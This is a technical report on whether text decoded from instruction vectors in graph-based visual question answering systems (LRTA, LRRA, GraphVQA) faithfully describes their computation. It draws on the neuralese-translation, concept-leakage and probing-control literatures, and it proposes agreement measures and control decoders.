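Finally, the engine adds up all the object vectors, weighted by their scores, to make the new history vector:

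$$h_m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^m \, o_i$$

In this last formula, $i$ counts the objects and does not refer to an instruction.

On the hamburger question, the first step should give the hamburger a high score, so that $h_1$ is close to the hamburger's object vector. In the second step, when the girl is the central node, the hamburger is one of her neighbours, and its feature vector combines four facts that the network needs: the neighbour is a hamburger, the edge to it means "holding", the previous step selected something that resembles it, and the instruction is to find a girl who is holding it. The context vector passes a weakened form of this information to the classifier, which should then select the girl. The fourth step filters for red, but the tray and the girl's coat are both red in the workshop version's scene graph, so this step needs the history vector to rule out the coat.

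Liang and colleagues call the history vector a weighted average, which is true only if the scores of all the nodes add up to one. They describe a classifier that labels each node as selected or not selected, so the scores may not add up to one. Suppose the girl scores 0.95 and each of the other 99 object vectors scores 0.01. A display of the selected nodes would show only the girl, but the other vectors would have a combined weight of 0.99 in the history vector. This problem is much smaller if the scores add up to one.

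### Answer: the full sentence

A last transformer writes the answer as a sentence, word by word, from the history vectors of all the steps:

$$(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_A) = \mathrm{Transformer}(h_1 \oplus h_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus h_M)$$

The words $a_1$ to $a_A$ form the full answer. Liang and colleagues regard this answer as a justification because it names the object on which a "yes" or "no" is based.

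According to this equation, the generator receives neither the question nor the instruction vectors, which is hard to reconcile with some ordinary questions. The tray in the figure is red and made of plastic. "What color is the tray?" and "What is the tray made of?" would each take two steps, and both steps would presumably select the tray. If the scores were exactly one for the tray and zero for everything else, the generator would receive the same history vectors for both questions and could not answer both correctly. So either the scores contain information beyond which node the engine selected, or the real system gives the generator an input missing from the equations. In either case, a person who sees the tray marked as selected could not tell from that what made the answer "red" and not "plastic".

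| Part | What people can read | What the next part receives |
|---|---|---|
| Look | names of objects, attributes and relations | object vectors and edge vectors |
| Read | "Relate: girl, holding" | the instruction vector $i_2$ |
| Think | the girl, marked as selected | the history vector $h_2$ |
| Answer | "Yes, there is a red tray." | nothing, as this is the last part |

### What training ties together

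Liang and colleagues gave each of LRTA's four parts its own gold labels in training, but at test time the system received only the image and the question. DETR started from weights that its developers had already trained, while all the other parts started from random weights. Each part has a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the gold output, and training reduces the sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{look}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{think}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}$$

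The parts exchange vectors instead of words, so training can trace an error in a later part back to the numbers an earlier part produced and adjust them. Passing text to the engine would interrupt this, much as choosing a single module at each step does in module networks.

This shapes $i_2$ in several ways at once. The decoder has to be able to write "Relate: girl, holding" from $i_2$, and the engine has to select the girl when it receives $i_2$. Errors in the final answer also affect $i_2$ through the engine. LRTA's decoder therefore differs from one trained on the vectors of a finished system, because LRTA's vectors changed during training so that the decoder could turn them into the right words.

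Training pushes the text toward the gold instruction and the selected nodes toward the gold selection. No term in the summed loss compares the text with what the engine did. If both match their gold versions, they also match each other, which may be the usual case on questions like those in the training data. But when the engine's selection differs from the gold one, the text loss still rewards the decoder for printing the gold instruction, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

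### Accuracy, and where the errors come from

The 2020 paper mainly compares LRTA with LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on large collections of images paired with text and then trained on GQA. LXMERT gives short answers, so Liang and colleagues added a decoder that writes full ones. They compared the two systems on testdev, one of GQA's test sets, and ran further experiments on the validation set with gold inputs in place of predicted ones.

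| System | Questions | Full answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | testdev | 28.00% | 56.20% |
| LRTA | testdev | 43.10% | 54.48% |
| LRTA | validation | not reported | 62.79% |
| LRTA with gold instructions | validation | 55.45% | 64.36% |
| LRTA with gold scene graphs | validation | 85.99% | 93.10% |
| Same, without relations | validation | 67.95% | 75.47% |
| Same, without attributes | validation | 67.79% | 78.21% |
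| Same, without either | validation | 50.15% | 61.15% |

LRTA was slightly worse than LXMERT at short answers and much better at full ones. If every correct sentence goes with a correct short answer, LRTA wrote the right sentence for about 79% of the questions whose short answer it got right, and LXMERT for about half. This comparison is too weak to support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that LXMERT often gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. LRTA was trained on gold node selections, which identify the object the sentence should mention, and LXMERT has no part that could use them. GQA's full answers also follow fixed templates, and the scoring required an exact match, so a sentence that named the right object but was worded slightly differently counted as wrong.

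The experiments with gold inputs suggest that most of LRTA's errors come from its scene graphs. Gold scene graphs raised short-answer accuracy on the validation set by 30 points, while gold instructions raised it by only 1.6. (The 64.36% should not be compared with the 54.48% in the second row, because the validation questions are easier for both systems.) With gold scene graphs, the parser, engine and answer generator gave the wrong short answer to only 6.9% of the questions. On their poster, Liang and colleagues name visual understanding as the bottleneck.

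The 1.6 points probably understate how often the parser is wrong, because correcting an instruction doesn't help if the system has not recognised the object it mentions. Tang and Ma (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering*, measured parser errors separately from vision errors on GQA. Their parser writes a program, and a symbolic executor, which is ordinary code with no neural network, runs it on a scene graph. With gold scene graphs, gold programs gave the right answer for 97.71% of the validation questions and the parser's own programs for 91.46%, so parser mistakes lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. The systems differ, so this is only a rough guide to LRTA, but it fits the idea that poor vision hides mistakes in the instructions.

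Neither of LRTA's gold-input experiments tests the decoded text. If the parser's vectors led the engine to the right nodes but the decoder wrote the wrong words, all the figures in the table would stay the same. The experiment with gold instructions does suggest that the engine could have worked from readable instructions without losing accuracy. But this holds only if the engine received nothing else about the question, and Liang and colleagues do not explain how they fed the gold instructions into it.

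### What Liang and colleagues did not measure

Liang and colleagues write that the readable output of each part makes errors easy to locate. For the instructions, this requires the text to match the vector, and the paper contains no measurement of that. It reports neither how often the decoder's text matches the gold instruction nor whether the text predicts which nodes the engine selects. Every step is right in the only worked example, the hamburger question, so it doesn't show how a person would find an error. A separate experiment, in which they masked words in the questions, tests how the system uses the question, not the decoder.

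The poster has the same gaps. It repeats the accuracy figures and adds a diagram of the engine that labels the second instruction vector "Relate: girl, holding", as if the vector and the phrase were the same thing. GraphVQA shares its first author with LRTA, and the instructions for its released code list LRTA as a related paper. Liang and colleagues explain there how to create program files from GQA's questions and how to run an adapted version of the dataset's official scoring script on the predicted answers, but they describe no step that scores instruction text.

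The first of the missing figures would have been easy to obtain, because GQA supplies a program for its validation questions. Tang and Ma published such a figure for their own parser.

### LRRA's program accuracy

*LRRA* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a system named for "Look, Read, Reasoning, Answer". Its description repeats LRTA's almost word for word, including the equations for the scene graph, the instruction vectors and the engine, and the sentence about passing the engine vectors instead of text. The main difference is that LRRA picks a short answer from the output of the last step instead of writing a sentence. It scored 57.12% on GQA, compared with 56.39% for LXMERT. Because LRRA's design is nearly the same as LRTA's, its result is not independent evidence for instruction decoding. Wan and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the decoder's text either.

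Wan and colleagues do report "program accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for it. In GQA's programs, a function such as "Relate: girl, holding" consists of an operation ("Relate") and its arguments ("girl, holding"). They report that 81.34% of the functions were correct on testdev. But their table's caption attributes the figures to a question parser and a symbolic executor, and the system they describe has no symbolic executor. The caption matches one by Tang and Ma nearly word for word.

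| Share correct | Tang and Ma, testdev | LRRA, testdev | Tang and Ma, validation | LRRA, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 97.31% | 96.65% | 99.01% | 97.49% |
| Arguments | 82.52% | 80.49% | 83.20% | 82.50% |
| Function (both correct) | 81.76% | 81.34% | 83.06% | 81.75% |

LRRA's testdev figures also contradict its definition of a correct function. A function counts as correct only if its operation and arguments are both correct, so there can't be more correct functions than correct arguments, but the table has 81.34% for functions and 80.49% for arguments. Either the definition or at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Tang and Ma's figures don't have this problem.

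Tang and Ma's results are the better guide to how well a parser of this period could write GQA programs. They trained a recurrent network to output an operation and its arguments at each step, choosing from 139 detailed functions, such as "filter color" and "verify material". Nearly all the mistakes were in the arguments. If the correct instruction were "Relate: girl, holding", a typical mistake would therefore be "Relate: girl, wearing" rather than "Filter: girl, holding". Mistakes in the arguments are harder to notice because the sequence of operations still makes sense.

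Their validation results also suggest that a program with mistakes often leads to the right answer. If each function had an independent 83% chance of being correct, fewer than half of all four-step programs would have no mistakes. But when the scene graph was correct, the parser's programs led to the right answer for 91.46% of the questions. Either most of the mistakes were in a small share of the programs, or many of them did not change the answer.

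In Tang and Ma's system, the executor runs exactly the functions that a person reads in the program. It selects regions of the image and passes them to LXMERT step by step, and LXMERT gives the answer. However, LXMERT also receives the whole question at the start, so the program accurately describes which regions the system selected but not everything that determined the answer. The system scored 58.50% on GQA, compared with 60.33% for LXMERT alone.

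### GraphVQA: instruction vectors without text

In GraphVQA, Liang and colleagues kept the instruction vectors and dropped most of the supervision. A transformer turns each question into exactly five vectors of 512 numbers, and a graph neural network with one layer per vector carries them out. Before layer $L$ runs, the system attaches the $L$-th instruction vector to the features of every node and edge:

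$$\hat{h}_i^{(L-1)} = [h_i^{(L-1)}; i^{(L)}], \qquad \hat{e}_{ij}^{(L-1)} = [e_{ij}^{(L-1)}; i^{(L)}]$$

Here $h_i^{(L-1)}$ is the current vector of node $i$, $e_{ij}^{(L-1)}$ is the vector of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. Each node then updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. In the most accurate version, the weight of each neighbour depends on the instruction. For the hamburger question, information has to travel from the hamburger to the girl, but the scene graph's edge runs from the girl to the hamburger. Liang and colleagues therefore add a reverse edge wherever one is missing, whose vector is the negative of the original edge's.

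The system starts from GQA's gold scene graphs, so it does not have to recognise anything in a picture. Its best version answered 94.78% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 88.43% for LCGN, the strongest earlier system in the comparison.

Liang and colleagues do not describe a decoder for GraphVQA's instruction vectors. GraphVQA learns only from final answers, so the five vectors do not have to match steps that a person would name. The question "What color is the tray?" needs two steps, but the model still produces five vectors, and nothing determines which of them, if any, means "Select: tray". The final classifier also receives a summary of the whole question, so information from the question can reach it without passing through the instruction vectors.

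GraphVQA's accuracy on gold scene graphs is slightly higher than LRTA's 93.10%, even though GraphVQA learned without gold instructions or gold node selections. The comparison is imperfect because LRTA had to write full sentences, but it suggests that instruction vectors can support accurate answers without being trained to match readable instructions. LRTA's high accuracy on gold scene graphs is therefore poor evidence that its engine uses the vectors as the decoded text describes.

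### Later systems that decode vectors into text

Later graph-based systems for GQA mostly provide other kinds of explanation. Tilli and Vu (2024), in *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, display the part of the scene graph that the system selected while answering. The documentation of ISubGVQA, a related code package, includes a question decoder class that produces a fixed number of instructions, but it lists no layer in that class for turning them into words. *From Pixels to Explanations* (2024), which cites LRTA, splits the question into subquestions and translates the result of each step into object names and boxes. A person can check these against the picture, but can't check an instruction phrase that way because it describes what the system was about to do.

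Methods closer to LRTA's exist for multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Because long reasoning is slow, some researchers replace the written steps with a few vectors and use a decoder to recover the text. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Heima, a 2025 system by Shen and colleagues that compresses each piece of reasoning into a single token and uses a decoder to reconstruct the text. According to *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), the decoder also receives prompts that help it interpret the token.

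*TTE-Flash* (2026) also has "think tokens" that people can decode into written reasoning. Decoded examples from models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 think tokens indicate that more tokens generally give better text, though better text does not necessarily match the model's computation more closely.

The closest parallel to LRTA is a system by Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*. Their model reasons through a short series of vectors $h_1$ to $h_K$, sometimes only three, and feeds each one back into itself as the next input. A smaller language model $D_\phi$ serves as the decoder. During training it has to write the text of the next reasoning step from the current vector:

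$$\hat{r}_{k+1} = D_\phi(h_k)$$

Here $\hat{r}_{k+1}$ is the predicted text of step $k+1$. The decoder's errors also adjust the main model, which makes the vectors easier to decode, much as in LRTA. The total loss again adds a term for the answer to terms for the decoder and for how well each vector predicts the next.

Hu and colleagues use the decoder for a different purpose, though. They found that a model trained to reason in vectors without such guidance easily produces meaningless ones and that its training becomes unstable. They use the decoder to prevent this and remove it before the model answers questions, which helps make the model about ten times faster than one that writes out its reasoning. LRTA could also drop its decoder before answering questions, but it would lose the text that Liang and colleagues present as part of its transparency. The text for $i_2$ in LRTA should describe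 what the engine does at step 2, while the text for $h_2$ in CoLT should describe the step after it, so a correct phrase in CoLT is more a prediction about the model's reasoning than a translation of the current vector.

Text supervision may also affect what the vectors contain. *ImgCoT* (2026) argues that vectors trained to reproduce written reasoning have to preserve word choice and syntax, and so capture the structure of the reasoning less well. The effect is probably smaller in LRTA, whose instructions are short and follow a fixed format, but there is a small case of it in the hamburger example, where the figure labels the object "burger" in the scene graph and "hamburger" in the instruction. The engine only needs a vector that leads it to the right node, even if that vector doesn't distinguish "hamburger" from "burger", as the decoder requires. Some of the information in $i_1$ may therefore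 be useful only to the decoder.

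## When would the decoded text be a correct translation, and how can it go wrong?

A decoder like LRTA's may find the right words in an instruction vector even if the engine depends on other information in that vector. Checking whether the words are a correct translation requires a definition of "correct" that applies to vectors. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed one in *Translating Neuralese* for a different system, in which two trained programs play a game and send each other vectors.

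### Translating a vector by the belief it produces

In one game, two cars must each reach a goal without colliding, and neither can see the other. The programs that drive the cars, called agents, exchange vectors at every step. An agent's vectors might encode its exact position or only that it is entering an intersection, and nobody can tell which by looking at the numbers. Ordinary machine translation doesn't help because it learns from matching pairs of sentences, and there are no such pairs of vectors and English phrases.

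Andreas and colleagues therefore compare messages by the situations they indicate. Suppose that agent $a$ observes $x_a$ and sends the message $z_a$ to agent $b$, which observes $x_b$. The message should give $b$ a belief about what $a$ is observing, in the form of a probability for each possibility:

$$\beta(z_a, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z_a, x_b) = \frac{p(z_a \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z_a \mid x'_a)\, p(x'_a, x_b)}$$

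Here $p(z_a \mid x_a)$ is the probability that $a$ sends this message when it observes $x_a$, and $p(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together. The agents don't have to calculate any of this. A researcher can calculate it from the agents' behaviour, and can do the same for English phrases using records of people playing the game.

Two messages have the same meaning if they produce the same belief in every context where they occur. The measure of a translation from $z$ to $z'$ is the average difference between the two beliefs:

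$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\, D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \;\middle|\; z, z' \right]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become less alike. The average gives more weight to contexts in which both messages are likely. The best translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest $q$. Andreas and colleagues estimate $q$ from samples because there are too many possible observations to sum over.

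Andreas and colleagues also considered matching messages by the action each one causes, but decided against it because they want translations that help people understand what a system is computing. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the speaker's shape. The closest translation of "hexagon" is "many", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator that aimed for the right action would therefore have to give the listener a false belief about the shape.

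Translating by belief still limits how badly the listener can act. If rewards lie between zero and one, the listener always picks the best action given its belief, and $q$ is at most $D$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward with translation}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with a shared language}] - \sqrt{2D}$$

The proof uses a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show that the average distance between the two beliefs is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. This distance counts twice, because the translated message can make the best action look worse than it is and another action look better. The listener therefore loses at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$ in reward. If $D$ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. If $D$ is 0.5 or more, the bound covers the whole range of rewards and guarantees nothing.

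Andreas and colleagues tested the method on the driving game and on two simpler games, in which the speaker indicates one of two colours or one of two bird photographs. For the driving game, the listener guessed which of two situations the speaker had been in. Random guessing scores 0.50 in all three tests. The "most common phrase" method in the table picks a phrase that people often use in the situations where the agent sends the vector.

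| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Human speaker, simulated human listener, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to simulated human, most common phrase | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to simulated human, closest belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human to agent, most common phrase | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
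| Human to agent, closest belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Matching beliefs worked better in every comparison. For colours, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with phrases from people. But the human listener in *Translating Neuralese* is a model that agreed with real people on only 77% to 83% of the items, and in the driving game the translated vectors were not much better than chance. When agents drove with translated messages from people, they earned an average reward of 1.54 with translations chosen by closest belief, 1.49 with the most common phrase and 1.35 with random translations. Two agents without translation earned 1.93. The evidence for the method is therefore good for games with a single message and fairly weak for a task with many steps.

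The comparison with the most common phrase matters for LRTA because its decoder also learns which words usually go with a vector, not how the vector affects the engine that receives it.

### A criterion for an execution engine

In LRTA, the parser is the speaker, the engine is the listener and the instruction vector is the message. Because the message is a command rather than a description, its meaning is easier to state in terms of the nodes the engine selects than in terms of beliefs. A sentence translates an instruction vector correctly if, over many images, the engine selects the same nodes for the vector that a person would select by following the sentence. This criterion is an adaptation made for this report, not one proposed by Andreas and colleagues.

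Let $S(v, G, h)$ be the set of nodes that the engine selects when it receives the vector $v$, the scene graph $G$ and the history vector $h$ from the previous step. Let $T(t, G, P)$ be the set of nodes that fit the text $t$, where $P$ is the set of nodes selected in the previous step. Over $n$ images, the agreement between vector and text is

$$A(v, t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, S(v, G_j, h_j) = T(t, G_j, P_j) \,\big]$$

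The bracket is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 otherwise. An agreement of 1 means the text correctly predicts every selection, and lower values give the kind of graded measure that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

LRTA's design would make this easy to measure. The parser computes the instruction vectors from the question alone, so a tester could take $i_2$ from the hamburger question and use it to run the engine on any other scene graph that contains a hamburger. To rule out mistakes from step 1, the tester could calculate $h_1$ with all the weight on the hamburger. The text for $i_2$ is "Relate: girl, holding", so the engine should select every girl who is holding the hamburger and nobody else.

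When meaning is defined by what the listener does, comparing the whole selection on many images is much less likely to bring back the problem with the levers than comparing only final answers. Many different selections lead to the same answer, just as shapes of the same size call for the same lever.

*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) takes a similar approach. It uses games in which a network has to describe some of the objects in a scene. To interpret one of the network's vectors, it applies both the vector and the logical form of a human description to the original scene and others, then compares which objects they pick out. A vector and a phrase might pick out the same objects in one scene by coincidence, but they are less likely to agree on every scene by coincidence as more scenes are added.

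The choice of images still limits what the criterion can show. If every hamburger in the test images is in a girl's hand, "girl, holding" and "person, holding" fit the vector equally well. Telling them apart requires a picture of a boy holding a hamburger.

### Two girls, one hamburger

By this standard, a decoder can go wrong in at least three ways. It may leave out information that is in the vector and that the engine uses. If the vector contains enough of the question, the decoder may work out the step from the question and so act as a second parser. It may also print the usual phrase regardless of what is in the vector.

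The omission is the hardest of these errors to notice. For example, a program for the question "What is the girl with the hamburger wearing?" might first select the girls, then keep those holding a hamburger, and then identify their clothes. The decoded text for the first step is "Select: girl", which matches the gold instruction. But the vector for that step also contains "hamburger", so the engine already selects only the girl with the hamburger. The second step then removes nothing, and the answer is still correct.

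Suppose there are 100 test images, each with exactly one girl holding a hamburger. She is the only girl in 90 of them, and the other 10 include a second girl without a hamburger.

| | One girl | Two girls | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Text matches the gold instruction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Answer is correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Text predicts the engine's selection | 90 | 0 | 90 |

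Text accuracy and answer accuracy are both 100%, so neither reveals the problem. The agreement $A$ is 0.90, which could be mistaken for a good translation with some noise. The 90 images with one girl can't distinguish "girl" from "girl with a hamburger", and the text is wrong in all 10 images that can. Someone who checks ten images at random has about a one in three chance of seeing none with two girls. It is therefore better to report agreement separately for images in which different readings of the vector would lead to different selections.

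A tester can also look for omissions without deciding what the text should select. "What is the girl with the ball wearing?" would have the same first-step text as the hamburger question. If the engine selects a different girl for each question at that step, in the same picture, the two vectors must differ in a way that the text doesn't show.

This example is invented, but trained modules sometimes perform part of a neighbouring step's work. For example, a "find" module in Hu and colleagues' work put weight on the word "right".

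### Does supervising the selections solve this?

A defender of LRTA could reply that its training rules the example out, because Liang and colleagues supervised both the selections and the text, which pushes them toward the same annotation. In the 10 pictures with two girls, the correct selection for "Select: girl" is both girls, so the engine would have a higher loss whenever it missed one.

This is a good reply, since large mismatches are unlikely on questions similar to those in the training data. If the text is right in 95% of the steps and the selection is right in 90%, then both are right, and therefore agree, in at least 85%. The argument doesn't apply to GraphVQA, which learns only from answers.

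The reply is weaker for rare cases. LRTA has 100 object vectors per image, so 100 images require 10,000 decisions about whether to select a node. In the example, the engine gets 10 of these wrong, one for each girl it misses. Its accuracy per node would be 99.9%, and if the loss were an average over nodes, these errors would add so little to it that training would do little to correct them. Liang and colleagues do not report how often the engine's selections were correct, by node or by step.

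The annotation may also be inconsistent with itself. According to Stanford's documentation of the GQA files, each step of a gold program has an operation and an argument, which is usually an object's ID. In *gqa_examples50.json*, a sample of the dataset on GitHub, one entry has the question "Which type of clothing is not white?" and the answer "suit". Its steps are "select: clothing (693480)", "filter color: not(white)" and "query: name", and 693480 is the suit's ID. But the entry links the word "clothing" in the question to a different object, so the first step could apparently have selected something else.

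An engine that learned from these IDs would select only the suit in the first step, before any instruction about colour. A decoder that learned from the words would print "Select: clothing". Both would match their gold labels, but the text would omit part of what the engine had done. Whether this affected LRTA depends on how Liang and colleagues produced their gold selections, which they don't explain. If they ran the programs on the scene graphs, the first step would select all the clothing, which would match the text. If they used the IDs, the supervision that was supposed to keep the text and the selections consistent would have made them differ.

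Training pushes the decoder towards the gold instruction whatever the engine selects. Any mismatch between the decoded text and the engine's selection will therefore probably occur mostly when the answer is wrong, which is when people most need the trace.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have measured a similar problem in concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "increased tremors", and then uses only these scores to predict a label, such as Parkinson's disease. The names of the concepts are supposed to explain the prediction. Information leakage means that the scores also contain information that the names don't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label as

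$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for a concept, $C_i$ is the concept's true value and $Y$ is the label.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as its only concepts. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Because these values were the same for every digit, a model that used only the concepts would be right 50% of the time, but the actual model was right 69% of the time.

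The concept scores were soft, meaning they were probabilities rather than "yes" or "no". A 9 might look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the difference between two very low scores for "is a 4" can reveal which digit is in the picture. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that this direction alone could predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The part of the model that produced the scores had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so leakage can occur even when the final task has no influence on how the scores are learned. In LRTA, the final task does influence the instruction vectors, because training adjusts them to reduce errors in the answer.

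Training everything together can make the leakage almost complete. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two of them. A network given the true values of these two reached an AUC of 0.875, where 1 means that every positive case ranks above every negative one. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have contained nearly everything it needed about the third concept.

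An instruction vector is like a soft score in a concept bottleneck model, and its decoded text is like the concept's name. The text "Select: girl" is the same whether or not the vector also contains "hamburger", and a vector has much more room for extra information than a single score does. LRTA has one advantage because its gold selections limit what the engine may do at each step, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model has labels only for the concepts and the final answer.

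Replacing soft scores with a plain yes or no often helps. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back to about 0.5 on datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can also capture a good deal about the image, so this doesn't fully solve the problem.

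Leakage is hard to notice from a model's results. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage doesn't directly affect performance, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy but leak different amounts. Leakage persists in some current designs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports results for several designs retrained on concept labels that had been shuffled between images, so that the labels were unrelated to the pictures. The accuracy of two designs fell to about chance, as it should. Another, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as with the correct labels.

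A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the prediction, either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had by far the lowest leakage about the label, at 0.0017 compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model. Its leakage was low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. LRTA's text could also have low leakage because the prediction doesn't depend on it.

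### The second parser and the usual phrase

Each of LRTA's instruction vectors comes from a transformer that reads the whole question, so each vector could contain the whole question and its own step number. A decoder with this information could parse the question itself and work out that the second step of the hamburger question should be "Relate: girl, holding". The text would then be a correct parse of the question even if the engine did something different. LRTA's decoder is a transformer, which is powerful enough to make this a realistic possibility.

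A decoder can also score well by guessing the most common word. Suppose that out of 100 training instructions that relate a girl to a hamburger, 95 have "holding" and 5 have "eating". A decoder that always prints "holding" is right 95% of the time but gets every "eating" instruction wrong. Training discourages this, because a decoder that used the vector could get all 100 right, but the five "eating" examples influence training much less than the other 95. Andreas and colleagues similarly criticise using the most common phrase as a translation, because it can be selected whether or not it is informative.

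Neither problem has to show up in the decoder's loss. The usual loss for one instruction is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(t_m \mid i_m)$$

where $t_m$ is the gold text and $i_m$ is the vector. If this is close to zero on new questions, the decoder can recover the text from the vector. That is a real result, since it excludes a vector that has lost the instruction altogether. But the formula doesn't mention the engine, so a low loss can't show which information in the vector the engine uses.

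The equations for the engine make the gap concrete. Two of its networks receive $i_m$, and a network of this kind normally begins by multiplying its input by a learned matrix. Call the parts of these matrices that apply to the instruction $W_1$ and $W_2$. If there is a vector $u$ for which

$$W_1 u = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad W_2 u = 0,$$

then adding $u$ to $i_m$ changes nothing in the engine. It could still change the text from "girl" to "boy" if the decoder is sensitive to $u$. In the training data, the part of the vector that determines the word and the part that determines the selection would nearly always match. On an unusual question they might not.

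Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found informative messages that had almost no effect on their recipient. They trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs, in which each agent could send a message before acting. In the smallest games, the messages scored 0.202 on a measure of the information they shared with the sender's next action. When Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it, the original messages still scored 0.198, so they had become informative even though the recipient could not use them. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message had almost no effect on what the other agent did.

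They traced this to a part of the network that each agent used both to choose its action and to write its message. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. LRTA's decoder and engine also share the instruction vector, so the text could match the selection without reflecting the part of the vector that causes it. The parallel is limited because, according to the published equations, LRTA's engine gets information about the question only from these vectors. It therefore has to use something in them, but what it uses is still an open question.

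GraphVQA's engine may not need its instruction vectors for most questions. When Liang and colleagues removed them from the engine in the simplest version, accuracy on gold scene graphs fell only from 90.18% to 85.70%. The final classifier still received a summary of the question, which was presumably enough for most answers. If someone trained a decoder for these vectors, a readable instruction and a correct answer would therefore be weak evidence that the engine had needed the instruction.

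### A control decoder

To check whether LRTA's decoder is acting as a second parser, a researcher could train a control decoder with the same design and give it the question and the step number but no instruction vector. If both decoders get 95% of the instructions right, the accuracy of the text is no evidence that the vector contributed anything beyond the question. If LRTA's decoder gets 95% and the control gets only 75%, the vector makes the instruction easier to recover, and LRTA's decoder is probably not doing all the parsing itself.

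Tang and Ma's parser, a recurrent network that uses only the question, is 83% accurate, so the same accuracy for LRTA's decoded text would be unremarkable. A transformer parser would probably be more accurate, which would raise the standard for LRTA.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide a more careful version of this comparison. A probe is a small network that researchers train to predict some property from a larger network's vectors. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline $B$ together with the vector $\phi(X)$, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the vector. The result is the difference in performance:

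$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

For LRTA, $B$ would be the question and the step number, and $\phi(X)$ would be $i_m$. Both probes need the baseline because a vector can lack some of the baseline's information and still add something useful. In the language model ELMo, the first layer seemed to contain more information about parts of speech than the second, at 0.20 bits above the baseline compared with 0.16. When the probes also received the baseline, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the gap had come from information that the baseline already provided.

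However, LRTA computes $i_m$ from the question, so the vector can't contain any information about the instruction that the question lacks, and a perfect control decoder would always do at least as well. Hewitt and colleagues discuss this in general and compare it to an encrypted document, which contains the same information as the original but is much less useful to most readers. The control measures whether the parser has made the instruction easier for a given kind of decoder to extract. The result depends on how powerful that decoder is, so the comparison should include a simple decoder as well as a transformer.

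Other controls test how much the decoder can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) pairs the real task with one that has arbitrary labels. These don't correspond to anything in the network, so a probe has to learn them by itself. For LRTA, a researcher could assign a random phrase to each noun, so that every instruction about a girl becomes "Filter color: blue". If the decoder learns these phrases as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones is less informative. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used random answers to test the vectors of models that process images and text. At one position, probes predicted the real answers more than 25 percentage points better than the random ones. At the position where the models feed their own vectors back in as input, the difference was under 10 points.

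To test whether the decoder is only producing the usual phrase for each step, the researcher could shuffle the instruction vectors between questions, keep them at the same step, and retrain the decoder. Any remaining accuracy must come from what is common at that step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, shuffling the labels among states at the same position. Probes with the real labels outscored those with shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, so the real probes had picked up more than the position.

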